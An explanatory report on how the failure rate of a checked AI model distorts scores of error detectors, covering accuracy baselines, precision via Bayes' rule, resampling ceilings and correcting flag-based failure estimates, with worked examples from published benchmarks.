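# How a model's failure rate distorts the evaluation of error detectors

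## What an error detector is and how it is scored

An error detector is a procedure that judges whether an AI model's answer is wrong. Developers use one when a system produces more answers than people can check. A person may then review a suspicious answer, or the system may discard it and try again, or look for more information first. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) let a language model consult supporting documents only when its answer had a low confidence score. On a set of trivia questions, this recovered 95% of the achievable gain in accuracy with 58% of the searches.

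Researchers score an error detector by running it on answers they already know to be right or wrong and comparing its labels with the correct ones. The results are easy to misread because several of the usual measures depend on how often the answering model fails as well as on the detector. The same detector can therefore look excellent or poor depending on which model produced the answers.

### The parts of an evaluation

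The checked model produces the work that the detector examines. This work consists of answers or, if the model is an agent (a model that carries out a task with tools such as a browser or a code editor), whole task runs. A reference label marks each answer as right or wrong. The detector receives the question and the answer and predicts the label.

The source of the labels depends on the task. In mathematics, labels are easy to obtain. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as correct when its final answer matches the known solution, which software can mostly check. Other tasks need human labellers. For *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024), fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent about 90 hours labelling 900 responses from the older models GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. One person judged each response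 and another verified the judgement. Labellers have a still more demanding task in the Remote Labor Index (Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents on real freelance projects. They compare the agent's work with that of a paid professional and decide whether a client would accept it.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) calls the finished collection of prompts, responses and labels a "golden set", as distinct from a benchmark, which is a set of prompts for comparing the models that answer them. A score on a golden set is supposed to describe the detector rather than the model whose responses it checks.

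### Kinds of detector

*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) sorts detectors into four families, which differ in the information they use and how much compute they need.

- **A language model that gives a verdict.** Someone prompts a model, often a large one, to say whether the answer is correct. Such a judge can pick up subtle faults, but according to *HalluScan* (2026) it also brings its own tendency to hallucinate, that is, to produce fluent falsehoods.
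- **A probe on activations.** Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text, and a probe is a small classifier that takes them as input. The main probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) are linear, so that each amounts to a weighted sum of the activations at one layer and one position in the text. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, read the activations after the question but before the first word of the answer, and so predict the failure of an answer that does not yet exist.
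- **A confidence score.** This is a calculation on the probabilities that the checked model gave to its own output. It costs almost nothing, but it misses errors that the model makes with high confidence.
- **Agreement among repeated samples.** The checked model answers the same question several times, and disagreement counts as a sign of error. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, also describes a variant that rephrases the question between attempts.

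The last family takes a lot of computation. In *Grad Detect*'s (2026) comparison, plain agreement took five times the computation of a single answer, and semantic entropy, which groups the samples by meaning before measuring their spread, took ten times. Probes and confidence scores added almost none. The differences between these methods do not matter for scoring, since any of them can end in a flag or a pass.

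### The two-by-two table

In this example, the model being checked gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. The detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and passes 90% of the correct ones. Sorting the answers by whether they are correct and whether the detector flagged them gives four counts.

| | Detector flags the answer | Detector passes the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | 160 | 40 | 200 |
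| Answer is correct | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The 40 are misses and the 80 are false alarms. Five measures follow from the table.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate (π) | Share of all answers that are wrong | 200 / 1,000 | 0.20 |
| Sensitivity (s), or recall | Share of wrong answers that the detector flags | 160 / 200 | 0.80 |
| Specificity (c) | Share of correct answers that the detector passes | 720 / 800 | 0.90 |
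| Precision | Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 160 / 240 | 0.67 |
| Negative predictive value | Share of passed answers that are correct | 720 / 760 | 0.95 |

The failure rate is also called the base rate or the prevalence of errors. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 0.88.

Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from one row of the table, which contains only wrong answers or only correct ones. Doubling the number of wrong answers would therefore change neither value, provided that the additional errors are as easy to spot as the old ones. Precision and negative predictive value are each calculated from one column, which mixes wrong answers with correct ones. These two values change when the mix changes, even if the detector treats each answer as before.

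The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the detector flags, here 80 of 800, or 10%. It equals one minus the specificity. The share of flags that are false is one minus the precision, here 80 of 240, or 33%. Readers often confuse the two, so a developer who reads "10% false alarms" may expect nine flags in ten to be right, when only two in three are.

### Verdicts, scores and thresholds

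The table needs a yes or a no for every answer, but many detectors produce a number instead. Ghasemabadi and Niu's detector, Gnosis, takes in the checked model's internal signals over the whole answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. One minus that probability serves as an error score. To turn scores into verdicts, someone has to pick a threshold and flag every answer whose error score is above it.

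Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Suppose the example detector has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 might raise the number of flagged errors from 160 to 180 and the number of false alarms from 80 to 200. Sensitivity would then be 0.90 and specificity 0.75, even though the detector would be no better or worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones. Researchers therefore often report a measure that needs no threshold, such as AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly drawn correct one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

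A language model can supply a score as well as a verdict. Xie and colleagues ask the checked model whether its own answer is correct, allow only Yes or No, and read off the probabilities of the two words:

confidence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model puts 0.6 on Yes and 0.2 on No, its confidence is 0.75 and the error score is 0.25. The probability matters because a model that nearly always answers Yes may still give Yes a lower probability when the answer it is assessing is wrong. In *Grad Detect*, models judged their own trivia answers correctly 49–54% of the time, which is about chance. Xie and colleagues tested five models on trivia questions from the same source and found AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.86. The two experiments used different measures and prompts, so the gap is only suggestive.

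A score can rank answers well and still be badly off as a probability, so 0.5 may be a poor threshold. For Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, Xie and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.78 on the trivia questions without supporting text, but an average gap of 41 percentage points between the model's confidence and its actual accuracy. Finding a sensible threshold requires labelled answers. Collot and colleagues advise using a separate batch for this, because a threshold tuned on the golden set will seem to perform better there than it would on other answers.

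A detector tuned on separate data may still be inaccurate if the checked model changes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses an automated judge to decide whether a client would accept an agent's work on the Remote Labor Index. The judge's developers tuned one threshold so that it accepted 3.3% of the work of four earlier models, the same rate as human evaluators. The judge then accepted 17.9% of the work of GPT-5.5, a newer model, while humans accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. Matching the overall rate was also a weak test, because a judge can accept the right number of projects but the wrong ones.

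Detectors that only answer yes or no may also have something like a threshold, which changes with the prompt. Kamoi and colleagues asked 12 language models whether a response contained an error and varied the order of the two options. Listing "error" first raised sensitivity by an average of 16% with one wording of the question and 27% with another. The effect varied widely between detectors, and small changes to the prompt had little effect on the strongest models of 2024.

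### Which answers count as positive

The terms in the two-by-two table come from medical testing, where "positive" means that the patient has the disease. By analogy, a positive for an error detector is a wrong answer, and this report uses the word in that sense. Kamoi and colleagues do the same, as does *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), which tests whether language models can find faults in written requirements.

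Other researchers think of the detector as a filter that lets good answers through, so they call a correct answer positive. Zhou and colleagues define the true positive rate as the probability that a verifier accepts a correct response, which is specificity in this report. Their true negative rate is the probability that it rejects a wrong response, which is sensitivity in this report.

| Name of the measure | If wrong answers are positive | If correct answers are positive |
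|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, or recall | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| True negative rate | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.95 |

As Collot and colleagues point out, swapping the positive class exchanges sensitivity and specificity, so a reader who has both numbers loses no information. Precision is easier to misread, because the swap turns it into negative predictive value, a different quantity. If a paper reports a precision of 0.95 without naming the positive class, the detector's flags could still be wrong one time in three.

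Ghasemabadi and Niu avoid the ambiguity by reporting one such measure twice, once for each choice of positive class. When Gnosis checks a small Qwen3 model's answers to academic knowledge questions, the area under the precision-recall curve is 0.90 with correct answers as positives and 0.56 with errors as positives, though both figures are computed from the same scores on the same answers.

### Where the failure rate comes from

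The failure rate is the probability that a given model fails to solve a problem on one attempt, averaged over a set of problems. It equals one minus what Zhou and colleagues call the pass rate, which they estimate from 64 attempts per problem. The failure rate does not depend on the detector.

The failure rate depends on both the model and the task. On the three tasks that Kamoi and colleagues designed, GPT-4 failed about 62% of the time and Llama 2 70B about 80%. In tests by Xie and colleagues, Qwen3 4B got 7.5% of grade-school mathematics problems wrong and 46% of trivia questions, or 27% when the trivia questions came with a supporting text. GLM4 9B, a larger model from another developer, got 35% of the mathematics problems wrong. A detector with fixed sensitivity and specificity would have a different precision in each of these cases because the proportion of wrong answers differs.

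Failure rates vary widely among the models and tasks in current use. According to the launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, that model scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so it got about 4% wrong. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, a science benchmark. Agents fail even more often on long practical tasks. When the Remote Labor Index appeared, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard, so it failed on 97.5%. The best result the Center for AI Safety has published since then is 15.8%, for Anthropic's Fable 5. Part of that progress may come from better tools and a second agent that criticises drafts, so a failure rate applies to a model run with particular tools and a particular budget.

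A detector is hard to score when the model rarely fails or rarely succeeds. If a model fails 4% of the time, 1,000 answers contain 40 errors, and the detector's sensitivity must be estimated from those 40. In 2024, grade-school mathematics had already become too easy for the leading models to yield mistakes worth collecting, so Kamoi and colleagues designed tasks on which GPT-4 would fail more than half the time. If an agent succeeds on 2.5% of its tasks, 1,000 runs contain 25 successes, and changing the detector's verdict on one of them moves its specificity by four percentage points.

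## Why accuracy looks high when the checked model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds

A detector can reach a high accuracy without being able to tell wrong answers from correct ones if the model it checks nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. A rule that passes everything would be right 96% of the time on GPT-6 Astra's answers to GPQA Diamond. A rule that flags everything would have been right 97.5% of the time on the work of the best agent in the first Remote Labor Index results.

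A constant detector gives every answer the same verdict, so its accuracy depends only on the failure rate. A real detector's accuracy also depends on the failure rate, but less directly.

### How accuracy follows from the failure rate

Wrong answers make up a share π of all answers, and the detector flags a share s of them. Right flags are therefore a share πs of all verdicts. Correct answers make up the remaining 1 − π, and the detector passes a share c of them, which adds (1 − π)c. Together:

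accuracy = πs + (1 − π)c

For the example detector at a failure rate of 0.20, this gives 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.88, as in the two-by-two table.

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the failure rate. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* (Grunau and Linn, 2018) derives the same formula for medicine, with disease prevalence in place of the failure rate. It also rearranges the formula as c + π(s − c), which shows that accuracy rises with the failure rate if sensitivity is higher than specificity, falls if sensitivity is lower, and stays the same if the two are equal.

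The formula also applies to constant detectors, which give every answer the same verdict. A detector that flags every answer has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its accuracy is π. One that passes every answer has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its accuracy is 1 − π. The better of the two therefore has an accuracy of max(π, 1 − π). Flagging a random share q of the answers cannot improve on this, because the resulting accuracy, πq + (1 − π)(1 − q), always lies between 1 − π and π.

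| Failure rate | Accuracy of the example detector | Accuracy of the better constant detector | Verdict of the constant detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.899 | 0.99 | Every answer is correct |
| 5% | 0.895 | 0.95 | Every answer is correct |
| 50% | 0.850 | 0.50 | Either |
| 95% | 0.805 | 0.95 | Every answer is wrong |
| 99% | 0.801 | 0.99 | Every answer is wrong |

The example detector has the same sensitivity and specificity in every row, but its accuracy is 0.895 at a failure rate of 5% and 0.850 at 50%. Accuracy alone therefore makes the result at 5% look better, even though the detector is 5.5 percentage points less accurate than a constant detector at 5% and 35 points more accurate than one at 50%.

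Real medical tests show the same pattern. Grunau and Linn take an exercise test for coronary disease with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 91%. In the original study, 65% of the 350 patients had the disease and the test was 71% accurate. Grunau and Linn calculate that its accuracy would be 89.4% in low-risk patients (5% prevalence), 75.5% in medium-risk patients (50%) and 63.1% in high-risk patients (90%). The test is most accurate in the low-risk group, but a doctor who declared every patient in that group healthy would be right more often, 95% of the time.

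### When a detector beats a constant verdict

Suppose that failures are in the minority, so that the constant detector to beat is the one that passes everything. The two detectors agree on every answer that the real detector passes. They differ only on the answers that it flags. A right flag gains one correct verdict over the constant detector, and a false alarm loses one. The real detector is therefore more accurate only if its right flags outnumber its false alarms:

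πs > (1 − π)(1 − c), or s / (1 − c) > (1 − π) / π

In other words, more than half of the flags must be right.

If successes are in the minority, the constant detector to beat flags everything, and the two detectors differ only on the answers that the real detector passes. It needs more right passes than misses:

(1 − π)c > π(1 − s), or c / (1 − s) > π / (1 − π)

For the example detector, s / (1 − c) is 0.80 / 0.10, or 8. It is therefore more accurate than a detector that labels every answer as correct only if there are fewer than eight correct answers for every wrong one, a failure rate above about 11%. Similarly, c / (1 − s) is 0.90 / 0.20, or 4.5, so it is more accurate than a detector that labels every answer as wrong only if the failure rate is below about 82%. Outside that range, one of these constant detectors is more accurate.

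Suppose the checked model gives 1,000 answers. If 50 are wrong, the example detector flags 40 of them, but it also flags 95 of the 950 correct answers. It therefore gives 55 fewer correct verdicts than passing everything would. If 950 are wrong, the detector passes 45 of the 50 correct answers, but it also passes 190 of the wrong ones. It therefore gives 145 fewer correct verdicts than flagging everything would.

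The condition is very hard to meet when the failure rate is close to 0% or 100%. At a failure rate of 1%, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 needs a false-alarm rate below 0.8% to beat the constant detector. At a failure rate of 99%, a detector with a specificity of 0.90 needs a sensitivity above 0.99 to beat it.

Weather forecasters faced this problem in the 1880s. According to NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, J. P. Finley issued 2,803 forecasts, of which 100 called for tornadoes, and claimed to be between 95.6% and 98.6% accurate. He would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had forecast "no tornadoes" every time. That figure implies about 50 tornado cases, so at most about half of his 100 warnings could have been right, and he could hardly have been more accurate than the constant forecast.

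Finley's forecasts were still informative. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, gives them a score of 0.52 for separating tornado cases from the rest. The score is the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate, so any constant forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. A forecaster or detector can therefore have skill even when a constant forecast is more accurate.

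The detector may still be useful in practice, because a miss and a false alarm lower accuracy by the same amount but rarely do the same harm. In the example with 50 wrong answers, the detector prevents 40 misses but raises 95 false alarms. This is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a false alarm, which may well be the case if a false alarm only means that a person reads a correct answer.

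Any accuracy figure should be reported alongside the accuracy of a constant detector, which always predicts the more common class, but researchers have often left this comparison out. In *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, Brabec and Machlica (2018) say they came across several machine-learning papers whose proposed method was less accurate than a constant detector. They don't name the papers, so the number can't be checked. They also cite a survey of 517 papers on imbalanced data, 201 of which used accuracy even though the researchers knew about the imbalance. If the rarer class makes up 1% of the data, a constant detector is 99% accurate, but a reader who doesn't know this may think an accuracy of 97% is good.

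### How the failure rate can reverse a ranking

The failure rate can also affect which of two detectors looks better. Suppose detector A flags outputs readily, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60, while detector B flags them sparingly, with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.95.

| Failure rate | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Accuracy of the better constant detector |
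|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.905 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.545 | 0.90 |

On a strong model's answers, B is 27.5 percentage points more accurate than A. On a weak model's answers, A is 32.5 points more accurate than B. But B beats the constant detector by only half a point in the first test, and A trails it by three points in the second. In each test, the more accurate of the two detectors scores well mostly because it tends to give the verdict that is usually right for the model being checked.

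A and B are equally accurate at the failure rate where A's advantage on wrong answers balances B's advantage on correct ones. A's sensitivity is 0.40 higher and B's specificity is 0.35 higher, so A is more accurate when 0.40π > 0.35(1 − π), or when the failure rate π is above about 47%. If one detector has both higher sensitivity and higher specificity, it is more accurate at every failure rate.

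The same thing happens when a developer compares two thresholds for one detector. Lowering the example detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raises its sensitivity to 0.90 and reduces its specificity to 0.75. At a failure rate of 20%, this lowers accuracy from 0.88 to 0.78. At a failure rate of 80%, it raises accuracy from 0.82 to 0.87. A developer who picks the threshold with the highest accuracy will therefore choose a lower one when the checked model fails more often. If the failure rate is extreme enough, no ordinary threshold meets the break-even condition, and the most accurate choice is to flag everything or nothing, even if the detector's score is informative.

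### Detectors from 2024 against "always wrong"

Kamoi and colleagues collected their 900 responses in early 2024 for a benchmark called ReaLMistake. They wanted errors that a model makes naturally and that people can label without much disagreement. They therefore excluded tasks such as summarising, where readers may differ over what is important enough to include, and most questions that demand expert knowledge, because the answers would have been too hard to label.

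The responses came from three tasks. In the first, a model had to write a mathematical word problem that met a list of requirements, and then solve it. In the second, it had to compare every piece of information in a claim with a set of evidence. In the third, it had to answer a factual question, or say that the question was unanswerable if it contained a mistake or required knowledge from after a given date. A detector that called every response wrong would have had an accuracy equal to the model's failure rate, about 62% for GPT-4 and 80% for Llama 2 70B.

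Kamoi and colleagues use a different baseline. Their random detector predicts an error as often as errors occur, so that with a failure rate of 80% it flags 80% of the responses at random. It flags a wrong response with probability π and passes a correct one with probability 1 − π. Its accuracy is therefore:

π² + (1 − π)²

For Llama 2's word problems, the random detector scores 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, while the constant detector scores 0.80. For GPT-4's word problems, the scores are 0.53 and 0.62. The random detector is easier to beat because it sometimes picks the less common verdict, which lowers its accuracy.

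Each checked model has 36 results, from 12 detectors on three tasks. The following counts compare the published accuracies with the two baselines.

| Checked model | Results | Better than the random detector | Better than "always wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36 | 12 | 3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 4 | 2 |

The two results that beat "always wrong" on Llama 2's responses came from two versions of GPT-4 checking the word problems. They were 83.4% and 85.9% accurate, against 80.0% for "always wrong". That test had only 160 responses, so the smaller lead could be due to chance. On a sample of the same material, human experts were 97% to 100% accurate on Llama 2's responses, so a detector could beat the baseline by much more.

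Most of these detectors did badly on accuracy, but some were more informative than others with a higher score. On Llama 2's fact-checking responses, the January 2024 version of GPT-4 was 60.2% accurate as a detector, while Llama 2 70B, checking responses from its own model, was 71.7% accurate. GPT-4 flagged 55% of the wrong responses and Llama 2 flagged 83%. Solving the accuracy formula for specificity shows what happened on the correct ones:

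c = (accuracy − πs) / (1 − π)

The failure rate was 80.6%, which implies a specificity of about 0.83 for GPT-4 and about 0.25 for Llama 2. Llama 2 flagged 83% of the wrong responses but also about 75% of the correct ones, so its flags carried little information. It scored higher than GPT-4 because it flagged more responses, and most responses were wrong. If half the responses had been correct and each detector had kept its sensitivity and specificity, GPT-4 would have been about 69% accurate and Llama 2 about 54%.

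Newer models have replaced all 12 detectors, so these results don't show what a current detector can do. But the baselines are the same for any detector tested at these failure rates.

### An agent that succeeds in one run out of ten

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested detectors on an agent that rarely succeeds. Their benchmark, SILENT-Bench, covers silent failures, in which an agent leaves a task unfinished but produces no error message and ends with a fluent reply. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, acts as a customer service agent for an airline and a shop, while another model plays the customer. A run succeeds if the company's database ends up in the right state, whatever the agent told the customer. Only 64 of the 660 runs succeeded, so a detector that labeled every run a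 failure would be right about 90% of the time.

Naagarajan and Streif used another open model, Mistral Small 24B, to read each transcript and rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the run had failed. It scored 640 runs at 100 and the other 20 at 0. The 640 included all 64 successes, so the judge correctly flagged 576 failures and missed 20. Its accuracy was 87% and its sensitivity 0.97, which would look respectable in a summary. But its specificity was 0, and it was less accurate than a constant detector flagging every run as a failure.

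A second version of the prompt required a yes-or-no answer. With it, the judge labeled 99.1% of the runs, or about 654, as failures. Its accuracy must therefore have been between 89.4% and 91.2%, depending on how many of the remaining six runs were successes. Choosing those six runs at random would also have given an accuracy in that range.

Because the judge gave nearly every run the same verdict, Naagarajan and Streif also recorded the probability it assigned to "failed", to see whether that was more informative. This probability varied between runs, so it could rank them, but its AUROC was 0.433 (95% interval 0.358 to 0.501). On average, the judge assigned a slightly higher probability of failure to the successful runs (0.955) than to the failed ones (0.937). This is strong evidence that the probability didn't help find the failures, but only weak evidence that it tended to rank successes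 above failures, because the interval just includes 0.5.

One likely reason is that the transcript does not always show whether the run succeeded. Some tasks require no change to the database, so a successful run can end with the same transfer to a human as a failed one. The judge had access to neither the database nor the task specification. The result also comes from one model with one ranking prompt. Naagarajan and Streif cite a parallel study of a related benchmark in which none of five judges exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 with any of five prompting strategies.

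Other detectors did better on the same 660 runs, including two that measure only how long a run is.

| Detector | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judge | 0.433 | 0.358–0.501 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.564–0.723 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.652–0.777 |
| Activation detector | 0.787 | 0.708–0.857 |

The activation detector measures how far the agent's activations just before each step are from the average for successful runs, and uses the largest distance as the score for the whole run. It needs no examples of failure. To keep the test fair, Naagarajan and Streif left each successful run out of the average before scoring it.

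Transcript length was an unreliable sign of failure. Its AUROC was 0.740 on the airline tasks, where failing agents tended to work longer before giving up, but 0.456 on the shop tasks. The activation detector scored 0.783 on the airline tasks and 0.794 on the shop tasks. Part of its success came from length, however, since its overall AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679 after a statistical correction for transcript length. The detector also had an advantage over the judge, which saw no examples of successful runs.

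A shortage of successes limits this kind of detector as well as the test of it. Naagarajan and Streif could not repeat the experiment with Qwen2.5 7B, another small model, because it succeeded in only 3 of its first 50 airline runs and 3 of the next 55. They estimate that collecting 64 successes would have taken roughly a thousand runs on a set of only 50 different tasks.

Naagarajan and Streif instead used grade-school mathematics, where the same method can check models with very different failure rates. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 71% of the problems, while Qwen2.5 32B failed on about 15%. A detector that always predicted failure would have been 71% accurate on the first model, and one that always predicted success would have been about 85% accurate on the second. The activation detector's AUROC was also higher for the second model, at 0.81 compared with 0.65, but across all the arithmetic tests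 they found no such trend between success rate and AUROC.

Accuracy would have understated the activation detector's performance. On a smaller set of 165 airline and shop runs, with 144 failures and 21 successes, Naagarajan and Streif set its threshold to allow about 10% false alarms. The published rates correspond to 80 flagged failures and 2 flagged successes, so the detector classified 99 runs correctly, an accuracy of 60%. Flagging every run would have given an accuracy of 87%. Judged by accuracy, the detector looks far worse than the judge that flagged every success. Its precision was 98%, compared with 87% for flagging every run.

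## What a flag or a pass is worth at different failure rates

The activation detector in SILENT-Bench had a precision of 98% largely because the agent failed 87% of the time. If it flagged the same shares of failures and successes as it did there, its precision would be about 23% on an agent that failed 5% of the time and about 6% on one that failed 1%. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a detector should rank runs for review rather than replace review.

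A person who relies on a detector sees its verdict but not whether the model actually made an error, so they need to know how often a flag or a pass is right.

### Bayes' rule for flags and passes

Bayes' rule turns the probability of a flag given a wrong answer into the probability of a wrong answer given a flag. Right flags are a share πs of all answers, as in the accuracy formula, and false alarms are a share (1 − π)(1 − c). Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

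precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − c))

The same reasoning applies to passes:

negative predictive value = (1 − π)c / ((1 − π)c + π(1 − s))

For the example detector, the formulas give these values:

| Failure rate | Flagged answers that are wrong (precision) | Passed answers that are correct (negative predictive value) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.998 |
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.82 |
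| 95% | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.999 | 0.04 |

When 1% of the checked model's answers are wrong, 13 of every 14 flags are false alarms, and when 95% are wrong, four of every five answers that pass are still wrong.

The verdicts are still evidence in both cases, as the rule shows when written in odds:

odds that a flagged answer is wrong = π / (1 − π) × s / (1 − c)

A flag from the example detector always multiplies the odds of an error by 8. At a failure rate of 50%, it raises them from 1:1 to 8:1. At 1%, it raises them only from 1:99 to 8:99. A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 4.5, which raises the probability from 5% to 19% at a failure rate of 95%, and from 99% to 99.8% at a failure rate of 1%.

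### Alarms for rare events

This problem arose in computer security long before it arose with language models. Intrusion detection systems monitor computer networks for attacks, which make up a tiny share of network activity. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false-alarm rate, rather than the share of attacks detected, limits how well such a system can work. In the 2000 journal version, Axelsson added that trustworthy alarms may in some cases require an unattainably low false-alarm rate.

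At a failure rate of 1%, raising the example detector's sensitivity from 0.80 to 1.00 would only raise its precision from 7% to 9%. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% instead would raise precision to 45%.

Alarms can be useful even when precision is low. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that responding to every alarm is costly, but ignoring the alarms makes the system useless. For a language model, a second check that takes few resources may be enough for the flagged answers. At a failure rate of 1%, the example detector flags about 11% of the answers, and these contain 80% of the errors.

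### Trying again until the detector passes an answer

A model that rarely succeeds can try a task many times and submit the first answer that passes the detector, a method called resampling. This works well if the detector never passes a wrong answer, as with software that checks formal proofs. With an imperfect detector, resampling can raise accuracy only up to a limit, no matter how many times the model tries.

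Suppose each attempt at a task is independent and has a 5% chance of being correct, and the example detector's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. An attempt then has a 4.5% chance of being correct and passing, a 19% chance of being wrong and passing, and a 76.5% chance of being flagged. After a flag, the model tries again with the same chances. An answer that passes therefore has a 4.5 / (4.5 + 19), or 19%, chance of being correct. This is the negative predictive value, and it stays the same however many attempts were flagged before.

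More attempts do raise the chance that some answer passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for N attempts. If an attempt passes with probability a, then:

probability of submitting a correct answer = negative predictive value × (1 − (1 − a)^N)

| Attempts | At least one attempt is correct | At least one attempt passes | The submitted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
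| 1 | 5% | 24% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 74% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 93% | 18% |
| 20 | 64% | 99.5% | 19% |
| 100 | 99% | 100% | 19% |

After 100 attempts, the model has almost certainly produced a correct answer, but in four cases out of five it has submitted a wrong one.

This ceiling depends mainly on misses, while false alarms mostly lead to extra attempts. If the example detector raised no false alarms, the ceiling would rise only from 19% to 21%. If it missed 1% of the wrong answers instead of 20%, the ceiling would be 83%. Sensitivity is therefore the limiting factor for a model that nearly always fails, which is the reverse of Axelsson's conclusion.

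A stricter threshold can raise the ceiling for a detector that produces a score, if wrong answers become rarer among those that pass. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that accuracy on a given problem depends on the shape of the detector's ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. With unlimited computation, resampling reaches the same accuracy as generating many answers and submitting the one with the best score. They also show that results from a few attempts generally can't be used to predict accuracy after many, because two detectors may perform alike at lenient thresholds but differ at strict ones.

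### Resampling on real tasks

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling using two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the tests that came with each task as the detector and a much larger set of tests for the reference labels. Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong if they came from a weaker model. Some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, even with unlimited attempts. Iyengar found that these tests miss a larger share of a strong model's wrong programs, but the weaker models' higher failure rate outweighed that effect.

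Real tasks also differ in difficulty, so an answer that passes on a later attempt is less likely to be correct than one that passes early. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this by modeling tasks as either easy or hard, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total. Llama solves them 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt therefore has an 84% chance of being correct. The chance falls to 58% if the first pass comes on the second attempt and 42% if it comes on the third, because a task that Llama has already failed is probably a hard one.

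If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should stop after two attempts, even if further attempts are free. In experiments on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues found that when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four models they compared. When a wrong program did enough harm, it was best not to try at all. These results come from short programs, older models and human-written tests that raised no false alarms, so the limits will differ elsewhere.

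Iyengar tested resampling on a wider range of tasks, again with published answers from mostly older models. Llama 3 8B solved problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems, and even a perfect detector would have found few or no correct answers to those.

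Using more detectors doesn't necessarily raise the ceiling either. Iyengar used eight language models to judge answers to MATH-500, a related set. A randomly chosen judge passed 51% of the wrong answers and 93% of the correct ones. A majority vote over nine such calls passed 53% of the wrong answers and 96% of the correct ones. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, and a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight. Their mistakes overlapped less on the GPQA science questions. There, using nine calls instead of one reduced the number of wrong answers passed by a quarter and raised the final accuracy after 64 attempts by 4.8 percentage points.

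### Estimating the failure rate from the flags

Developers also use detectors to measure how often a model fails, by running one on thousands of unlabelled answers and counting the flags. The flagged share, however, includes false alarms and leaves out misses:

flagged share = πs + (1 − π)(1 − c)

For a model that fails 2% of the time, the example detector flags 0.016 + 0.098 = 11.4% of the answers. A developer who took this for the failure rate would overstate it almost sixfold. For a model that fails 95% of the time, the detector flags 76.5% of the answers, which understates the failure rate. False flags and missed failures cancel out at a failure rate of one third, so models that fail less often than that look worse than they are, and models that fail more often look better. Even when the detector checks two models equally well, it shrinks the difference between their failure rates to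 70% of its true size.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, which solves the equation for π:

π = (flagged share + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, this is (0.114 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.014 / 0.70 = 0.02, which matches the true failure rate of 2%.

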